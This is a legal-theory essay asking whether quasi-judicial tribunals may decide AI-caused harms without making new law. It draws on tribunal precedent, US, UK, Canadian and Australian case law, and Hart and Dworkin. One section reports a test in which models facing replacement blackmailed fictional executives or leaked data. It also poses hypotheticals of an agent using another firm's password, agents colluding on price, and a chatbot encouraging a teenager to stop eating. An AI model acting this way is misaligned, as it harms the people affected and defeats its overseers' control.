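# Can a quasi-judicial tribunal decide AI-caused harms when it cannot make new law?

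## What a quasi-judicial tribunal is and why new AI cases seem beyond it

A quasi-judicial tribunal is a body outside the ordinary courts that finds facts, applies law to them and issues a decision that affects the parties' rights. A statute normally creates it and fixes what it may decide. Most cases concern modest matters, such as a refused benefit or a building permit, and a tribunal is usually cheaper and quicker than a court. A few recent cases arose from something an artificial intelligence (AI) system did. Lawyers commonly describe tribunals as applying existing law and leaving new law to courts and legislatures. Much of the existing law took shape before anyone had AI systems in mind, so it is doubtful whether a tribunal can decide these new cases at all.

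### Tribunals and their neighbours

The Canadian Encyclopedia's *Administrative tribunals* explains that tribunals are seen as quasi-judicial because, like courts, they find facts and can affect personal rights. They are, however, specialised government agencies whose members are typically appointed for their expertise in one field. Their procedure is looser than a court's, and the rules of evidence do not usually apply, but their decisions must still rest on cogent evidence. Admin Law BC's *Tribunals*, a guide for the public in British Columbia, gives the example of someone who loses a job, is refused employment insurance by a federal agency, and has the complaint heard by a tribunal. Many tribunals depend on a court to enforce their orders. In British Columbia, a tribunal's order in a small claim takes on the force of a court order once a party files it with the Provincial Court, under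 the statute cited in the Civil Resolution Tribunal's *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024).

Tribunals in this sense are a twentieth-century invention. Jacobs (2016), in the Legal Action Group textbook *Tribunal Practice and Procedure*, traces the exclusively judicial kind in Britain to the local pension committees of 1908 and the national insurance umpire of 1911. In 1932 the Donoughmore Committee recommended leaving judicial decisions to the ordinary courts and using tribunals only on special grounds and where their advantages were beyond question. The Franks Committee of 1957 did not want to limit tribunals in this way, and regarded them as machinery "for adjudication rather than as part of the machinery of administration".

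Judges have defined "quasi-judicial" in different ways. *Judicial nature of a tribunal*, another chapter of the same Legal Action Group textbook, gives the view of two Law Lords in a case reported in 1968 that a person acts quasi-judicially when they exercise the judicial power of the state without being a judicial officer. An Indian court, in a judgment on the legal database Legitquest, emphasised the duty to act judicially and held that a tribunal need not decide rights or issue enforceable orders to be quasi-judicial. The Law Lords' narrower definition is more useful for AI claims, since a person who has lost money or health wants an enforceable order.

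A court differs from a tribunal chiefly in the range of cases it can hear. Department of Justice Canada's *The judicial structure* explains that provincial courts try most criminal offences and also hear money and family matters, so the same court may hear a theft charge and a customer's suit against a roofer over a leaking roof. A tribunal hears only cases in its own field. *Quasi-Judicial*, a legal-encyclopedia entry, gives the American example of the Social Security Administration, which may resolve disputes about contributions and benefits but cannot decide tax or probate questions, even those that arise from the benefits.

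A regulator supervises a whole activity. It may write rules, issue licences and investigate before anyone has complained. In British Columbia, an apartment owner who believes the building's management has mishandled personal data can complain to the Information and Privacy Commissioner, and members of the Civil Resolution Tribunal have called that office the more appropriate place for such complaints. The roles of regulators and tribunals overlap, however, because many regulators also decide individual disputes, which is quasi-judicial work.

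An ombudsman investigates complaints of unfair treatment and usually can recommend a remedy but not order one. A family might complain to an ombudsman if their local council lost their housing application for six months. Some ombudsmen can make binding awards, and these differ little from tribunals. The Canadian Judicial Council's *Alternative to going to court* describes an arbitrator, by contrast, as a neutral professional who hears the parties and makes a final decision. A homeowner and a builder, for example, might agree in their contract to settle disputes this way. Justia's dictionary entry *quasi-judicial* counts arbitration as quasi-judicial too. But an arbitrator's power comes from the parties' agreement and does not ordinarily extend to people outside it, such as someone injured by an AI system who never signed anything.

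### Precedent, appeal and judicial review

A precedent is an earlier decision on the same point of law. It is binding if a later decision-maker must follow it, and persuasive if they may follow it but need not. *Precedent*, a chapter of Jacobs's textbook from Legal Action Group, treats these as stages on a spectrum with different foundations. Binding precedent rests on hierarchy, so a lower body must follow a higher one whatever it thinks of the reasoning. A persuasive decision carries weight mainly because of the quality of its reasoning. Only the principle that decided the case, which lawyers call the *ratio*, can bind, and a later judge may still distinguish the earlier case by finding it different enough that the principle does not apply.

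English tribunals use both binding and persuasive precedent. The First-tier Tribunal hears cases first and must follow decisions of the Upper Tribunal, which hears appeals from it. All tribunals must follow the Court of Appeal, but the First-tier Tribunal's own decisions are only persuasive. LEASE, an advice service, tells park home residents that an earlier tribunal decision may offer some insight but that other tribunals need not follow it. In British Columbia, a member of the Civil Resolution Tribunal described that tribunal's previous decisions as "not binding but which I find persuasive".

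A party who loses may have two ways to challenge the result. One is an appeal, in which a higher body reconsiders the decision within the limits the statute sets. An appeal from the First-tier Tribunal to the Upper Tribunal can be made only on a point of law, according to the Legal Action Group textbook, so a claimant whose only complaint is that the tribunal believed the wrong witness will usually fail. Some other statutes allow the appeal body to make the whole decision afresh.

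In judicial review, a court checks whether the tribunal acted lawfully. The court considers whether the tribunal had the power to make the decision, whether it treated everyone fairly and, for the most part, whether the outcome was reasonable. It usually doesn't matter whether the court would have reached the same outcome. In Canada, according to The Canadian Encyclopedia, superior courts keep this power even where a statute forbids any appeal. A court that finds a serious fault may quash the decision and send the matter back, but it very rarely substitutes its own finding for the tribunal's.

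### The textbook contrast

Introductory accounts often contrast courts with quasi-judicial bodies. In these accounts, courts must follow precedent and may create new law where no precedent exists, while quasi-judicial bodies usually don't have to follow precedent but must base their conclusions on existing law. Legal authority may not support all of this contrast.

Fine (1997), in *American Legal Systems*, calls the duty to follow higher courts in the same jurisdiction the defining principle of common law, the tradition of judge-made law that England passed on to most of the English-speaking world. According to a LexisNexis guide to the American legal system, when no statute or constitutional provision applies, judges decide from earlier decisions, policy and "a sense of inherent fairness", and the result is itself law. In countries with comprehensive legal codes, the guide notes, a judge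 who has to go beyond the code settles only that dispute and binds nobody else. The contrast between courts and tribunals therefore belongs to common-law countries and would need restating elsewhere.

There is less evidence for tribunals. The closest legal dictionary entry, FindLaw's *Quasi-Judicial*, comes from Merriam-Webster's Dictionary of Law and defines the word by "the adjudication of specific rights and obligations rather than the promulgation of rules". eXtension's *Legislative vs. Quasi-judicial decisions* applies the same distinction to town planning. An elected council's adoption of a plan or ordinance is legislative, while a decision applying it to a particular plot is quasi-judicial. The encyclopedia entry *Quasi-Judicial* also excludes rule making from an agency's quasi-judicial work.

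All three distinguish deciding a case from laying down a general rule. The textbook contrast also depends on the claim that a tribunal must stop when existing law does not settle a case, and none of the three states this. The claim about precedent needs qualifying too, because a tribunal may be free to depart from its own earlier decisions but still have to follow those of higher courts, as English tribunals do.

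### AI-caused harm and model behaviour

An AI-caused harm is a loss or injury that an AI system's output or action helped cause. The term includes frauds in which a criminal uses AI as a tool, where the wrongdoer is obvious. The more puzzling cases are harms that nobody set out to bring about, which Lavy, Munden and colleagues call "non-deliberate" in *Liability for AI harms under the private law of England and Wales*.

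They are possible because of how developers now build these systems. Older AI followed rules that people wrote, whereas a modern model learns patterns from enormous quantities of data, and even its developer (the organisation that builds it) may be unable to explain a given output. The deployer (the organisation that uses the model to serve customers or the public) generally knows even less. Model behaviour means whatever a trained model says or does, including things nobody instructed or expected. The Law Commission's *AI and the Law* (2025), a discussion paper from the law reform body for England and Wales, describes a test in which a developer placed sixteen advanced models in a simulated business and gave them simple tasks, then told them that the company would replace them or had changed its objectives. Some blackmailed fictional executives or leaked sensitive information to fictional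 competitors, even when expressly instructed not to.

Three examples illustrate the range of AI cases. In the simplest, *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, an airline's chatbot gave a customer wrong information about refunds, a mistake a clerk could also have made.

Next, suppose a lonely teenager talks to a companion chatbot every night for months, and its replies gradually start encouraging the teenager to stop eating. The record may contain no false statements. The harm builds up over thousands of messages that no employee wrote or read, and the teenager's own choices contribute to it.

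The hardest of the three is an act that nobody requested. A company asks an AI agent, a system that carries out multi-step tasks with little supervision, to repair some software. The agent hits an obstacle, finds another firm's password and uses it to enter that firm's computers. A person who did this knowingly would clearly have committed a wrong, but here no person knew. The Law Commission describes a commercial variant in which two competitors' agents collude on price without either business knowing.

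### The argument

Many legal rules depend on what someone did, knew or intended. According to Meghan Higgins of the law firm Pinsent Masons, present liability systems typically place responsibility on the person or company whose voluntary action or inaction caused the harm. Some rules also require the claimant or prosecutor to prove a mental element, which is a state of mind such as knowledge or intent. To convict someone of perjury, for instance, the prosecution must show that the defendant knew the statement was false or did not believe it to be true. An AI system has no legal personality, so nobody can sue or prosecute it, and rules of this kind can apply only to a human being or company connected with it.

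The Law Commission worries that this could produce "liability gaps", in which no natural or legal person is liable for what an AI system did. It also points out that many harms caused by humans create no liability either. The word "gap" by itself is broader and covers any situation in which existing law gives no answer, an unclear answer, or an answer that seems wrong.

Put together with the textbook contrast, the worry becomes an argument:

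(1) A quasi-judicial tribunal may only apply existing law.

(2) Existing law, written for human conduct, has no rule for some harms caused by model behaviour.

(3) To decide a case for which there is no rule is to make new law.

(4) So a quasi-judicial tribunal cannot decide those cases.

"Cannot" in (4) means "has no legal power to". A tribunal member could still write an order against the deployer of the agent with the borrowed password. But if the argument is sound, the order would exceed what the statute allows, and a court could quash it on judicial review.

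The conclusion follows if all three premises are true, but they are different kinds of claims. Premise (1) concerns the powers that statutes and courts have given to tribunals. Premise (2) concerns the content of the law and has to be checked for each harm, since a legal system might have a good rule for the chatbot's wrong answer and none for the agent's intrusion. Premise (3) is the thesis in legal theory that anyone who decides a case without a rule to apply makes new law. Making new law here means laying down a general rule that governs people other than the parties to the case.

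There is also a weaker argument, which grants the tribunal its power to decide:

(5) Even where a quasi-judicial tribunal can decide a case of AI-caused harm, its ruling does not settle the next one.

This requires only that the tribunal's decisions be persuasive and not binding. It does not depend on (2) or (3), and it applies to easy cases as much as to hard ones. If two customers got the same wrong answer from the same chatbot and brought the same claim before different members of the tribunal, one might win and the other lose.

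## What tribunals may do with precedent, new law and private claims

Premise (1) is that a quasi-judicial tribunal may only apply existing law. The textbook contrast behind it conflates four questions: whether a tribunal must follow higher courts, whether it must follow its own past decisions, whether its decisions bind anyone else, and whether it may announce new policy while deciding a case. A tribunal can have much freedom on one question and little on another, and the answers differ between countries.

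| | United States (federal agencies) | United Kingdom (First-tier and Upper Tribunal) | Canada |
|---|---|---|---|
| Must it follow higher courts? | Yes, though agencies sometimes resist a regional appeal court | Yes | Yes, with rare and reasoned exceptions |
| Must it follow its own past decisions? | Its adjudicators must follow those the agency treats as precedential, until it overrules them | First-tier: no. Upper: normally | No, but it must explain a departure from an established line |
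| Do its decisions bind others? | Appellate decisions often do, first-hearing decisions rarely | Upper: yes. First-tier: no | Generally no |
| May it announce new policy in a case? | Yes, if the agency has policymaking power | Upper: guidance only. First-tier: no | Only within the open terms of its statute |

### Following the courts and following itself

In Canada the leading authority is the Supreme Court's *Canada v. Vavilov* (2019), which held that a tribunal acts unreasonably if it interprets a statutory provision without regard to a court decision on the same provision. A tribunal that prefers another reading has to explain why, for example by showing that the court's interpretation does not work in an administrative setting. In some cases no explanation is enough, such as when an immigration tribunal has to decide whether someone's act would be a crime in Canada. It cannot read the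 criminal law differently from the criminal courts.

American agencies have at times been more defiant. The U.S. Supreme Court's *National Labor Relations Board v. Bell Aerospace Co* (1974) concerned whether 25 buyers in a company's purchasing department could unionise. The National Labor Relations Board, the federal agency that runs union elections and hears complaints of unfair labour practices, had recently decided that the labour statute protected managers unless their duties created a conflict of interest in labour relations. A federal appeal court in another region rejected that view in a different case, and the company asked the Board to reconsider. The Board replied that it disagreed with the appeal court and would follow its own decision. It could do so because a federal appeal court's rulings bind only within its region. When the case reached the Supreme Court, whose rulings bind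 nationwide, the Court held that the statute excluded all managerial employees and that the Board was not free to read it otherwise.

Tribunals have more freedom with their own past decisions. In *Vavilov* the Court repeated an earlier remark that "a lack of unanimity is the price to pay" for the independence of administrative decision-makers. It also held that people may expect like cases to be decided alike, whoever hears them. A member who departs from a long-standing practice or an established line of decisions must therefore give reasons for the departure, and a court will find the decision unreasonable without them. When members keep disagreeing about a point of law, a reviewing court may point out the disagreement and urge the tribunal to resolve it. Mondaq's *Don't just do it—justify it* reports that Canadian courts have continued to require adequate justification in later cases such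 as *Pepa v. Canada*.

A single ruling about a chatbot is hardly an established line of decisions, so the next member could probably disagree with it after a short explanation. A member would need a much better explanation to disagree with twenty consistent rulings.

According to Tax Journal's *How binding are FTT decisions*, the UK's Upper Tribunal, unlike the First-tier Tribunal, normally follows its own earlier decisions, but it can depart from any it is sure are wrong.

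### Tribunal decisions that bind other people

In much American practice, a tribunal's decision can bind later cases as well as the parties. The Administrative Conference of the United States (ACUS), a federal body that recommends improvements to agency procedure, addressed this in Recommendation 2022-4, *Precedential Decision Making in Agency Adjudication* (2022). The recommendation defines a decision as precedential when an agency's adjudicators must follow its holding unless they can distinguish the case or until the agency overrules it. Some agencies treat all their appellate decisions as precedential, and others only some. Officials who conduct the first hearing rarely issue precedential decisions.

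The Conference lists reasons for making a decision precedential, and the first is that it addresses an issue nobody has decided before. An agency's first ruling on harm done by an AI agent would easily qualify. The Conference also suggests that an agency consider inviting public comments before it makes an important decision precedential, since the ruling will affect people who had no part in the case. For the same reason, a federal statute generally bars an agency from relying on a decision as precedent against a private party unless the agency has indexed the decision and posted it online.

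Under British law, the Upper Tribunal rather than the First-tier Tribunal sets binding precedent. Part 1 of the Tribunals, Courts and Enforcement Act 2007, *Tribunals and Inquiries*, makes the Upper Tribunal, but not the First-tier Tribunal, a "superior court of record". Estates Gazette's *Precedent in tribunals* says that an Upper Tribunal decision may bind the tribunals below even if the Upper Tribunal did not label it as guidance.

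The power can extend beyond pure points of law. Some leaseholders have a right to buy the freehold or extend their lease, and the price depends partly on a discount rate, because the landlord would otherwise have waited years to get the property back. The Lands Tribunal, which the Upper Tribunal later replaced, set guidelines on that rate in *Sportelli*. Tanfield Chambers' case note *Sinclair Gardens Investments (Kensington) Ltd v Ray* reports that the Court of Appeal accepted that the Lands Tribunal was entitled to offer this guidance and to expect lower tribunals to follow it unless the legislature intervened. A landlord and tenant not involved in *Sportelli* could therefore find the rate more or less fixed before their own hearing.

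The Upper Tribunal sits outside the ordinary courts and hears mostly the disputes that tribunals have always heard, which is a reason to count it as a tribunal. Its status as a superior court of record is some reason to count it as a court instead. But rejecting it as a counterexample on that ground would make the claim that tribunals cannot bind anyone true partly by definition.

### New policy in the course of a case

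Premise (1) depends most on whether a tribunal may announce a policy and apply it in the same case. The main American authority is *SEC v. Chenery Corp.* (1947). The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) had to approve a plan for reorganising a utility holding company. While successive plans were before the SEC, the company's managers bought preferred stock that would have given them more than 10% of the new company's common stock. They committed no fraud and hid nothing, and no rule prohibited the purchases.

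The Commission still refused to let the managers profit from stock they had bought during the reorganisation. It first relied on principles of equity that it believed courts had established, but the U.S. Supreme Court rejected that order in 1943 because the judicial decisions did not support it. The Commission then reached the same result for a different reason. It drew on its experience of reorganisations and concluded that managers who buy stock during one have a conflict of interest, so the plan would not be "fair and equitable" as the statute required. The Court upheld this second order.

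The managers had argued that the Commission could only make a general rule for future cases and had to approve their own transaction. The Court disagreed, because an agency may face a problem it could not reasonably have foreseen, or know too little about one to fix a rule, and must still decide the case before it. If the managers' proposal was inconsistent with the statute, the lack of a rule covering it would not have justified approval. The Court accepted that the new standard worked retroactively, but observed that "Every case of first impression has a retroactive effect", whether a court or an agency decides it. The harm of retroactivity must be weighed against the harm of a result contrary to the statute's design.

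Chenery is therefore a direct counterexample to premise (1) as it stands. Justice Black wrote in a concurring opinion in the U.S. Supreme Court's *National Labor Relations Board v. Wyman-Gordon Co* (1969) that an agency exercising its quasi-judicial function must frequently decide cases "on the basis of new doctrines". In *Bell Aerospace* the Court applied the same approach to the 25 buyers. The Board could not change what the statute meant, but it could decide case by case which buyers counted as managers, even if that meant departing from its earlier decisions. Buyers' duties varied so much between companies that a general rule would have been of little use.

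These cases give only limited support to a tribunal hearing damages claims. The Court in *Bell Aerospace* noted that the case involved no fines or damages, and no new liability for past actions taken in good-faith reliance on the Board's statements. An AI developer could cite that passage in its defence if it had followed an agency's published advice and then had to pay damages under a standard the agency announced in the same ruling.

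A more serious difficulty is that the SEC and the Labor Board are not only tribunals. Congress put each in charge of a statute with open terms and let it make rules as well as decide cases. But in workplace safety, Congress separated those jobs. The Secretary of Labor writes the rules, and a separate commission hears employers who contest citations. In *Martin v. Occupational Safety and Health Review Commission* (1991), the Supreme Court held that the Secretary had the power to settle the meaning of an ambiguous rule, and that the commission had the non-policymaking powers of a court reviewing an agency. A new tribunal for AI claims would resemble that commission more than the SEC, unless its statute gave it a policymaking role.

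Even for agencies like the SEC, the power to make law by deciding cases is now under challenge. Lawson and Postell (2024) argue that lawyers have read far too much into *Chenery*, and that lawmaking by adjudication raises constitutional doubts serious enough to justify a presumption against it. In March 2026 the Sixth Circuit, the federal appeal court for Kentucky and three other states, acted on similar concerns in *Brown-Forman v. NLRB*. A union had lost an election at a bourbon distillery, but the Board ordered the distillery to bargain with it anyway, relying on a standard announced in an earlier case, *Cemex* (Bloomberg Government, *Sixth Circuit Dumps NLRB's Cemex Ruling to Police Elections*, 2026). A divided court found that *Cemex* was rulemaking disguised as the decision of a case.

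The court held that an agency may still create a general rule while deciding a case, but only if the rule is necessary to resolve that dispute, according to Morgan Lewis' *Sixth Circuit Rejects the NLRB's Cemex Bargaining Order Standard* (2026). The *Cemex* rule was unnecessary because the Board had also found the bargaining order justified under the older standard. Littler's *Sixth Circuit Points Out Limits NLRB Adjudicatory Rulemaking* adds that the Board had relied on its general observations instead of the facts of the case. Judge Mathis dissented, arguing that Congress had left the choice between rulemaking and adjudication to the Board, as Labor Relations Update's *On the Rocks* (2026) reports. In *The Trouble with Policing Adjudicatory Rulemaking*, Shahriari-Parsa calls the ruling perhaps the strongest attempt this century to limit lawmaking by adjudication.

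The majority's test is similar to the limit on courts, whose decisions bind only on the principle that decided the case. It would stop an agency from using a complaint about one chatbot to issue a code for all chatbots. The agency could still decide that the chatbot's operator should have warned the customer, if the complaint depended on that question, and a later adjudicator could treat that decision as precedent.

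Canadian tribunals also help develop the law, within narrower limits. The Court in *Vavilov* accepted that tribunals, along with the courts, help work out the precise content of the schemes they administer. A tribunal has much more room to interpret its statute when the statute uses a phrase such as "in the public interest" than when it gives a detailed definition. A tribunal cannot rewrite the statute, and it cannot ignore private law where private law governs the relationship between the parties.

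That last restriction matters for AI claims because most of them would rest on contract or negligence. A tribunal could not decide, for example, that a customer's contract with an airline has no bearing on what the airline's chatbot promised. But it need not apply private law exactly as a court would. The Court held that it may be reasonable for a tribunal to adapt a common-law doctrine to the administrative setting, and that a tribunal may be acting unreasonably if it applies one rigidly. This suggests that premise (1) is not a complete account of what tribunals do, since they can be faulted for applying existing law too mechanically.

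The British tribunals have no general policymaking power like the SEC's. The Upper Tribunal can settle the meaning of a statute and give guidance like that in *Sportelli*. The First-tier Tribunal often has to interpret unclear provisions too, but its interpretation decides only the case at hand.

### Who has the last word on the law

Even when a tribunal may interpret the law, its interpretation does not necessarily prevail. For forty years after the 1984 *Chevron* case, US courts accepted an agency's reasonable reading of an ambiguous statute. The Supreme Court ended this practice in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024), in which fishing companies challenged a federal rule that made them pay for observers on their boats. Judges must now decide for themselves what a statute means, although they may learn from an agency's experience. Where a statute leaves a choice to the agency,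 judges check that the agency stayed within its authority and reasoned properly.

*Loper Bright* did not overrule *Chenery*, but it makes the distinction between interpreting a statute and setting policy under it more important. Congress might, for example, require businesses that deploy AI agents to take "appropriate" precautions and leave an agency to decide what those are. Courts would decide whether someone who runs an agent at home as a hobby counts as a "business", while the agency would largely decide whether a business should have kept a log of its agent's actions. If a tribunal applied ordinary negligence law instead, it would have no delegated discretion of this kind, and courts would have the final say on every general question of law.

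Canadian courts defer more to tribunals. Under *Vavilov*, they usually review a tribunal's reading of the law for reasonableness too, so if a provision has two reasonable readings, the tribunal's choice stands. However, courts decide for themselves on constitutional questions, general questions of law of central importance to the legal system, boundaries between tribunals' jurisdictions, and questions of law when the legislature has provided an appeal to the courts. A question about liability for AI might be of central importance, but not merely because it is new.

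In the United Kingdom, a party can, with permission, appeal a point of law from the Upper Tribunal to the Court of Appeal, and the judges at each stage can substitute their own view of that point.

A tribunal can still answer an unclear legal question before a court has ruled on it. The tribunal's answer decides the dispute unless someone challenges it successfully. A reviewing court may overturn the answer because it is wrong without finding that the tribunal had no power to give it. Courts' final authority over the law therefore does not establish conclusion (4) of the argument, which requires that the tribunal lack that power.

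### Which disputes may go to a tribunal at all

Some constitutions also restrict which disputes a legislature may give to a tribunal. This restriction does not depend on premise (1), so it would apply even if every rule the tribunal needed were clear. It affects damages claims between private parties more than almost any other dispute.

The leading recent American case is *Securities and Exchange Commission v. Jarkesy* (2024). The SEC accused George Jarkesy, an investment adviser, and his firm of securities fraud. It heard the case itself, without a jury, and imposed a civil penalty of $300,000. The Supreme Court held that this violated the Seventh Amendment, which preserves the right to a jury in "Suits at common law".

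In Jarkesy's case, the Court asked whether the claim resembled those that common-law courts traditionally heard and whether the remedy was one they traditionally gave, and it gave more weight to the remedy. Securities fraud closely resembles common-law fraud, and only courts of law could enforce a monetary penalty meant to punish. There is an exception for "public rights", which are matters that the legislature and the executive could historically have settled without a court, such as tax collection, customs, immigration, public lands and government benefits. The Court conceded that it had never fully explained the difference between public and private rights, but held that this case clearly concerned private ones.

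A claim that an AI company carelessly injured a user looks even more private. Negligence is a traditional common-law action, and money damages are its traditional remedy. In *Jarkesy* the government brought the case, but the Court said this made no difference because the substance of the suit mattered. A claim by one private party against another is even further from tax or immigration cases. Congress therefore probably could not give a federal tribunal final power to award such damages against an AI company that wanted a jury.

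Congress might avoid the problem by creating duties with no common-law equivalent. In *Atlas Roofing*, the Court let an agency penalise employers under workplace safety rules because the cause of action was unknown to the common law, though it later read that case narrowly in *Jarkesy*. A duty to register a powerful AI model might still qualify, since eighteenth-century courts heard no similar claims. A statutory duty "not to injure users carelessly" would restate common-law negligence. A government fund that paid injured people would raise fewer difficulties than a tribunal that ordered companies to pay, because public benefits are an established category of public rights.

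In June 2026, the Supreme Court held that the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) did not violate the Seventh Amendment when it ordered AT&T and Verizon to pay penalties without a jury trial, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FCC v. AT&T* (2026). The 8–1 decision relied in part on an explicit right to a jury before the government could enforce the penalties, according to the Yale Journal on Regulation's *Finding Jarkesy's Limit* (2026). Bloomberg Law's *Supreme Court Says Quick Jury Trial Not Needed on FCC Fines* (2026) reports that the Court regarded the orders as statements of the agency's views that did not conclusively resolve anything.

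A federal AI tribunal might work similarly. It would investigate, find the company liable and set an amount, but the company would owe nothing until a jury had heard the case afresh. Mayer Brown's *Supreme Court Upholds FCC's Authority to Issue Non-Final Forfeiture Orders* (2026) stresses that the decision rested on the very limited effect of the FCC's orders. The design would give injured people a reasoned finding that might encourage settlement, but not the quick, cheap and enforceable order that makes a tribunal attractive. The FCC case also concerned penalties owed to the government, so applying it to private damages is an inference.

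These limits apply to federal tribunals. Neither the Seventh Amendment nor Article III, which reserves federal judicial power for federal judges, governs state proceedings. But state constitutions have their own guarantees of jury trial, and a state AI tribunal would have to comply with them.

Australia reached a similar position through the separation of powers. In *Brandy v Human Rights and Equal Opportunity Commission* (1995), a federal commission had upheld a worker's complaint of racial discrimination by a colleague and ordered the colleague to apologise and pay damages. Under the statute, registering the decision with the Federal Court gave it the same effect as an order of that court. The High Court held the arrangement invalid because only courts may exercise federal judicial power. Making an enforceable decision about the parties' existing rights was an exercise of that power, even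 though a court official had registered the decision.

A federal Australian tribunal could investigate an AI company and declare that it should pay, but the claimant could force payment only if a court decided the claim independently. The states have more freedom, and some of their tribunals already decide consumer disputes and make enforceable orders.

Canada's limit comes from section 96 of the Constitution Act 1867, whose text only gives the federal government the power to appoint each province's superior court judges. Courts have inferred that a province may not transfer the essential work of those judges to its own appointees. In a 1981 decision on Ontario's residential tenancies law, the Supreme Court of Canada set out a three-stage test, which asks whether the power resembles one that superior courts exercised when Canada was founded in 1867, whether the tribunal exercises it in a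 judicial way, and whether it is still a subsidiary part of a wider administrative scheme. Ontario's tribunal failed the test because its central function was to order evictions and compliance with the law.

Under the last stage of the test, a regulator that licensed and inspected AI companies and occasionally ordered compensation would have a better chance of being upheld than a tribunal that only decided damages claims. The amount of money also matters. In 2021 the Supreme Court of Canada held that Quebec could not give its provincially appointed court exclusive power over civil claims up to $85,000, but in 2022 British Columbia's Court of Appeal upheld the Civil Resolution Tribunal's power over certain motor-accident injury claims worth up to $50,000. Small consumer claims like *Moffatt* are probably safe, but a province would take a considerable risk if it let its tribunal hear a family's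 claim for several million dollars over a death.

The United Kingdom has no restriction equivalent to *Jarkesy* or section 96, so Parliament can send private claims to tribunals, including a tribunal for AI harms with power to award damages. Employment tribunals already award damages for breach of contract and compensation for discrimination. Fairness requirements would still apply, including the right to an independent and impartial tribunal.

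### The version of premise (1) that holds

As worded, premise (1) is false of agencies such as the SEC and the Labor Board, which may develop a new standard in a case and apply it to the parties when Congress has left them that choice. It is also doubtful for the Upper Tribunal, whose rulings on the law govern people who took no part in the case. A weaker version does hold for bodies that have disputes to decide but no policy to make and no power to bind others, such as the First-tier Tribunal and, for ordinary private claims, the Civil Resolution Tribunal:

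(1a) Such a tribunal must decide each case under the statutes and binding precedents in force, and may not make a general rule that binds people other than the parties.

Nothing in (1a) requires the tribunal to stop when those statutes and precedents give no clear answer. *Vavilov* treats interpreting unclear provisions as part of a tribunal's ordinary work. Premise (3) asserts that deciding a hard AI case necessarily means laying down a general rule. A tribunal of this kind would lack the power to decide such a case only if that were true.

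## When applying an old rule to a new thing becomes making law

The argument now depends on premise (3), that deciding a case that no rule covers means making new law. Legal philosophers have argued about a similar question since the 1950s, and their best-known example is a rule that bans vehicles from a park.

### Vehicles in the park

In *Formalism and Rule-Scepticism*, a chapter of *The Concept of Law* (1961), the Oxford philosopher H. L. A. Hart imagines a rule that bans vehicles from a park. The rule plainly covers cars, buses and motorcycles. It may or may not cover bicycles, roller skates or a child's electric toy car, because these share some features with a car and lack others. Hart calls this the open texture of law. Rules of interpretation reduce the uncertainty but cannot remove it, since they also use general words that someone has to interpret.

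Hart traces the problem to two human limits. Lawmakers cannot foresee every combination of facts, so they have not settled what they want in the cases they did not foresee. The people who banned vehicles from the park preferred quiet to cars, but they never considered whether to give up a little quiet for children with toy cars. Whoever decides that case must judge whether a toy car is similar enough to a real one in the respects that matter to the rule's purpose. The answer need not be arbitrary, but Hart regards it as "in effect a choice".

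Hart also thought that sceptics exaggerate how often this happens. People apply most rules to themselves without asking an official. And officials with the final word are not free to decide however they like. Hart compares them to the official scorer in a game, whose rulings are final but who still has a duty to apply the scoring rule and can apply it wrongly.

Lon Fuller of Harvard thought that Hart had conceded too little. According to *A Critical Guide to Vehicles in the Park* (Schauer, 2008), Fuller wanted to show that a rule's language could never determine a legal outcome by itself. His counterexample was a working army truck that local patriots want to mount on a pedestal in the park as a war memorial. The truck is a vehicle, but it would not disturb anyone's walk. If Fuller was right, even easy cases require a view of the rule's purpose, so a tribunal that could decide only what the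 words alone settle could decide almost nothing.

Hart partly supports premise (3). He writes that courts perform a "rule-producing function" at the edges of rules, which closely resembles an agency's use of a delegated power to make rules. But he is describing systems in which later courts must follow earlier decisions. A tribunal whose rulings bind nobody else faces the same choice about the toy car, but the next tribunal is free to choose again.

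### Principles, gaps and analogies

Ronald Dworkin, Hart's best-known critic, argued that judges still have law to apply in hard cases because the law contains principles as well as rules. His main example was *Riggs v. Palmer*, an 1889 New York case in which a young man had murdered his grandfather to inherit under his will. The statutes on wills made no exception for murderers. The judges found in the law a principle that no one should profit from their own wrongdoing, as Pomona College's *Dworkin on Hart* recounts, and the murderer did not inherit. In Dworkin's view, the judges applied existing law.

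Dworkin also accused Hart of confusing different kinds of discretion. A sergeant ordered to pick the five most experienced soldiers must use judgment to apply that standard, while a sergeant who may pick any five has no standard to apply. According to course notes from MIT OpenCourseWare, Dworkin's objection is that judges in hard cases must often exercise judgment, but Hart wrongly concluded that they therefore go beyond the laws they have to apply.

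If Dworkin is right, premise (3) almost never applies, because there is almost always some law to decide by. The Pomona lecturer doubts that principles could settle every case where Hart sees a need for discretion, and AI cases give some reason to agree. The principle in *Riggs* is little help when an AI agent causes a loss that nobody intended and nobody profits from. Two respectable legal principles, that people should answer for the tools they use and that nobody should pay without being at fault, would favor different parties in such a case.

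Joseph Raz agreed with his teacher Hart that the law sometimes has gaps, and tried to specify when. Timothy Endicott's *Raz on Gaps* lists three sources of gaps in Raz's account. The law may be vague, contain inconsistent rules with no way to tell which prevails, or refer to moral considerations, as English law does when it refuses to enforce certain immoral contracts. The third source is the most disputed, since it implies that judges have discretion whenever a legal rule uses a moral term. Raz did not regard mere silence as a gap, because an act that no law prohibits or penalises is lawful, and a claim based on it fails.

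Judges often fill gaps in the law by analogy. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precedent and Analogy in Legal Reasoning*, the judge finds an earlier case that raised a similar legal issue, works out why it was decided as it was, and asks whether the same reasons apply to the new facts. What counts as similar depends on the issue. A knife is like a gun if the issue is weapons, and like a teaspoon if the issue is cutlery. Similarly, an AI agent may be like an employee if the issue is who is responsible for a message, and like a photocopier if the issue is whether anyone knew what the message contained.

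An analogy does not bind a judge, who weighs it with other reasons, giving more weight to a close analogy than a remote one. Raz regarded reasoning by analogy as a way of making new law that fits well with the old, so he would have agreed with part of premise (3). But he also thought that the distinction between applying an existing law and applying a new one was "more a difference of degree than of kind" (quoted in Endicott, 2007, *Adjudication and the Law*).

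### Three claims about one AI agent

People use "gap" for at least three situations. A rule may contain an unclear term. A rule may be clear but require an element the case lacks, so the claimant loses, perhaps unfairly. Or no rule may cover the complaint at all. A hypothetical case can include all three.

Dana Reyes rents a flat from a company that uses an AI agent called Sam to answer tenants' messages. She writes to Sam for a year, believing Sam is a person. She gives notice and applies for a flat elsewhere, and the new landlord emails the company for a reference. The agent replies, without instructions from anyone, that she owes two months' rent, when in fact she owes nothing. She loses the new flat, spends $1,200 on temporary rooms, and brings three claims to a tenancy tribunal.

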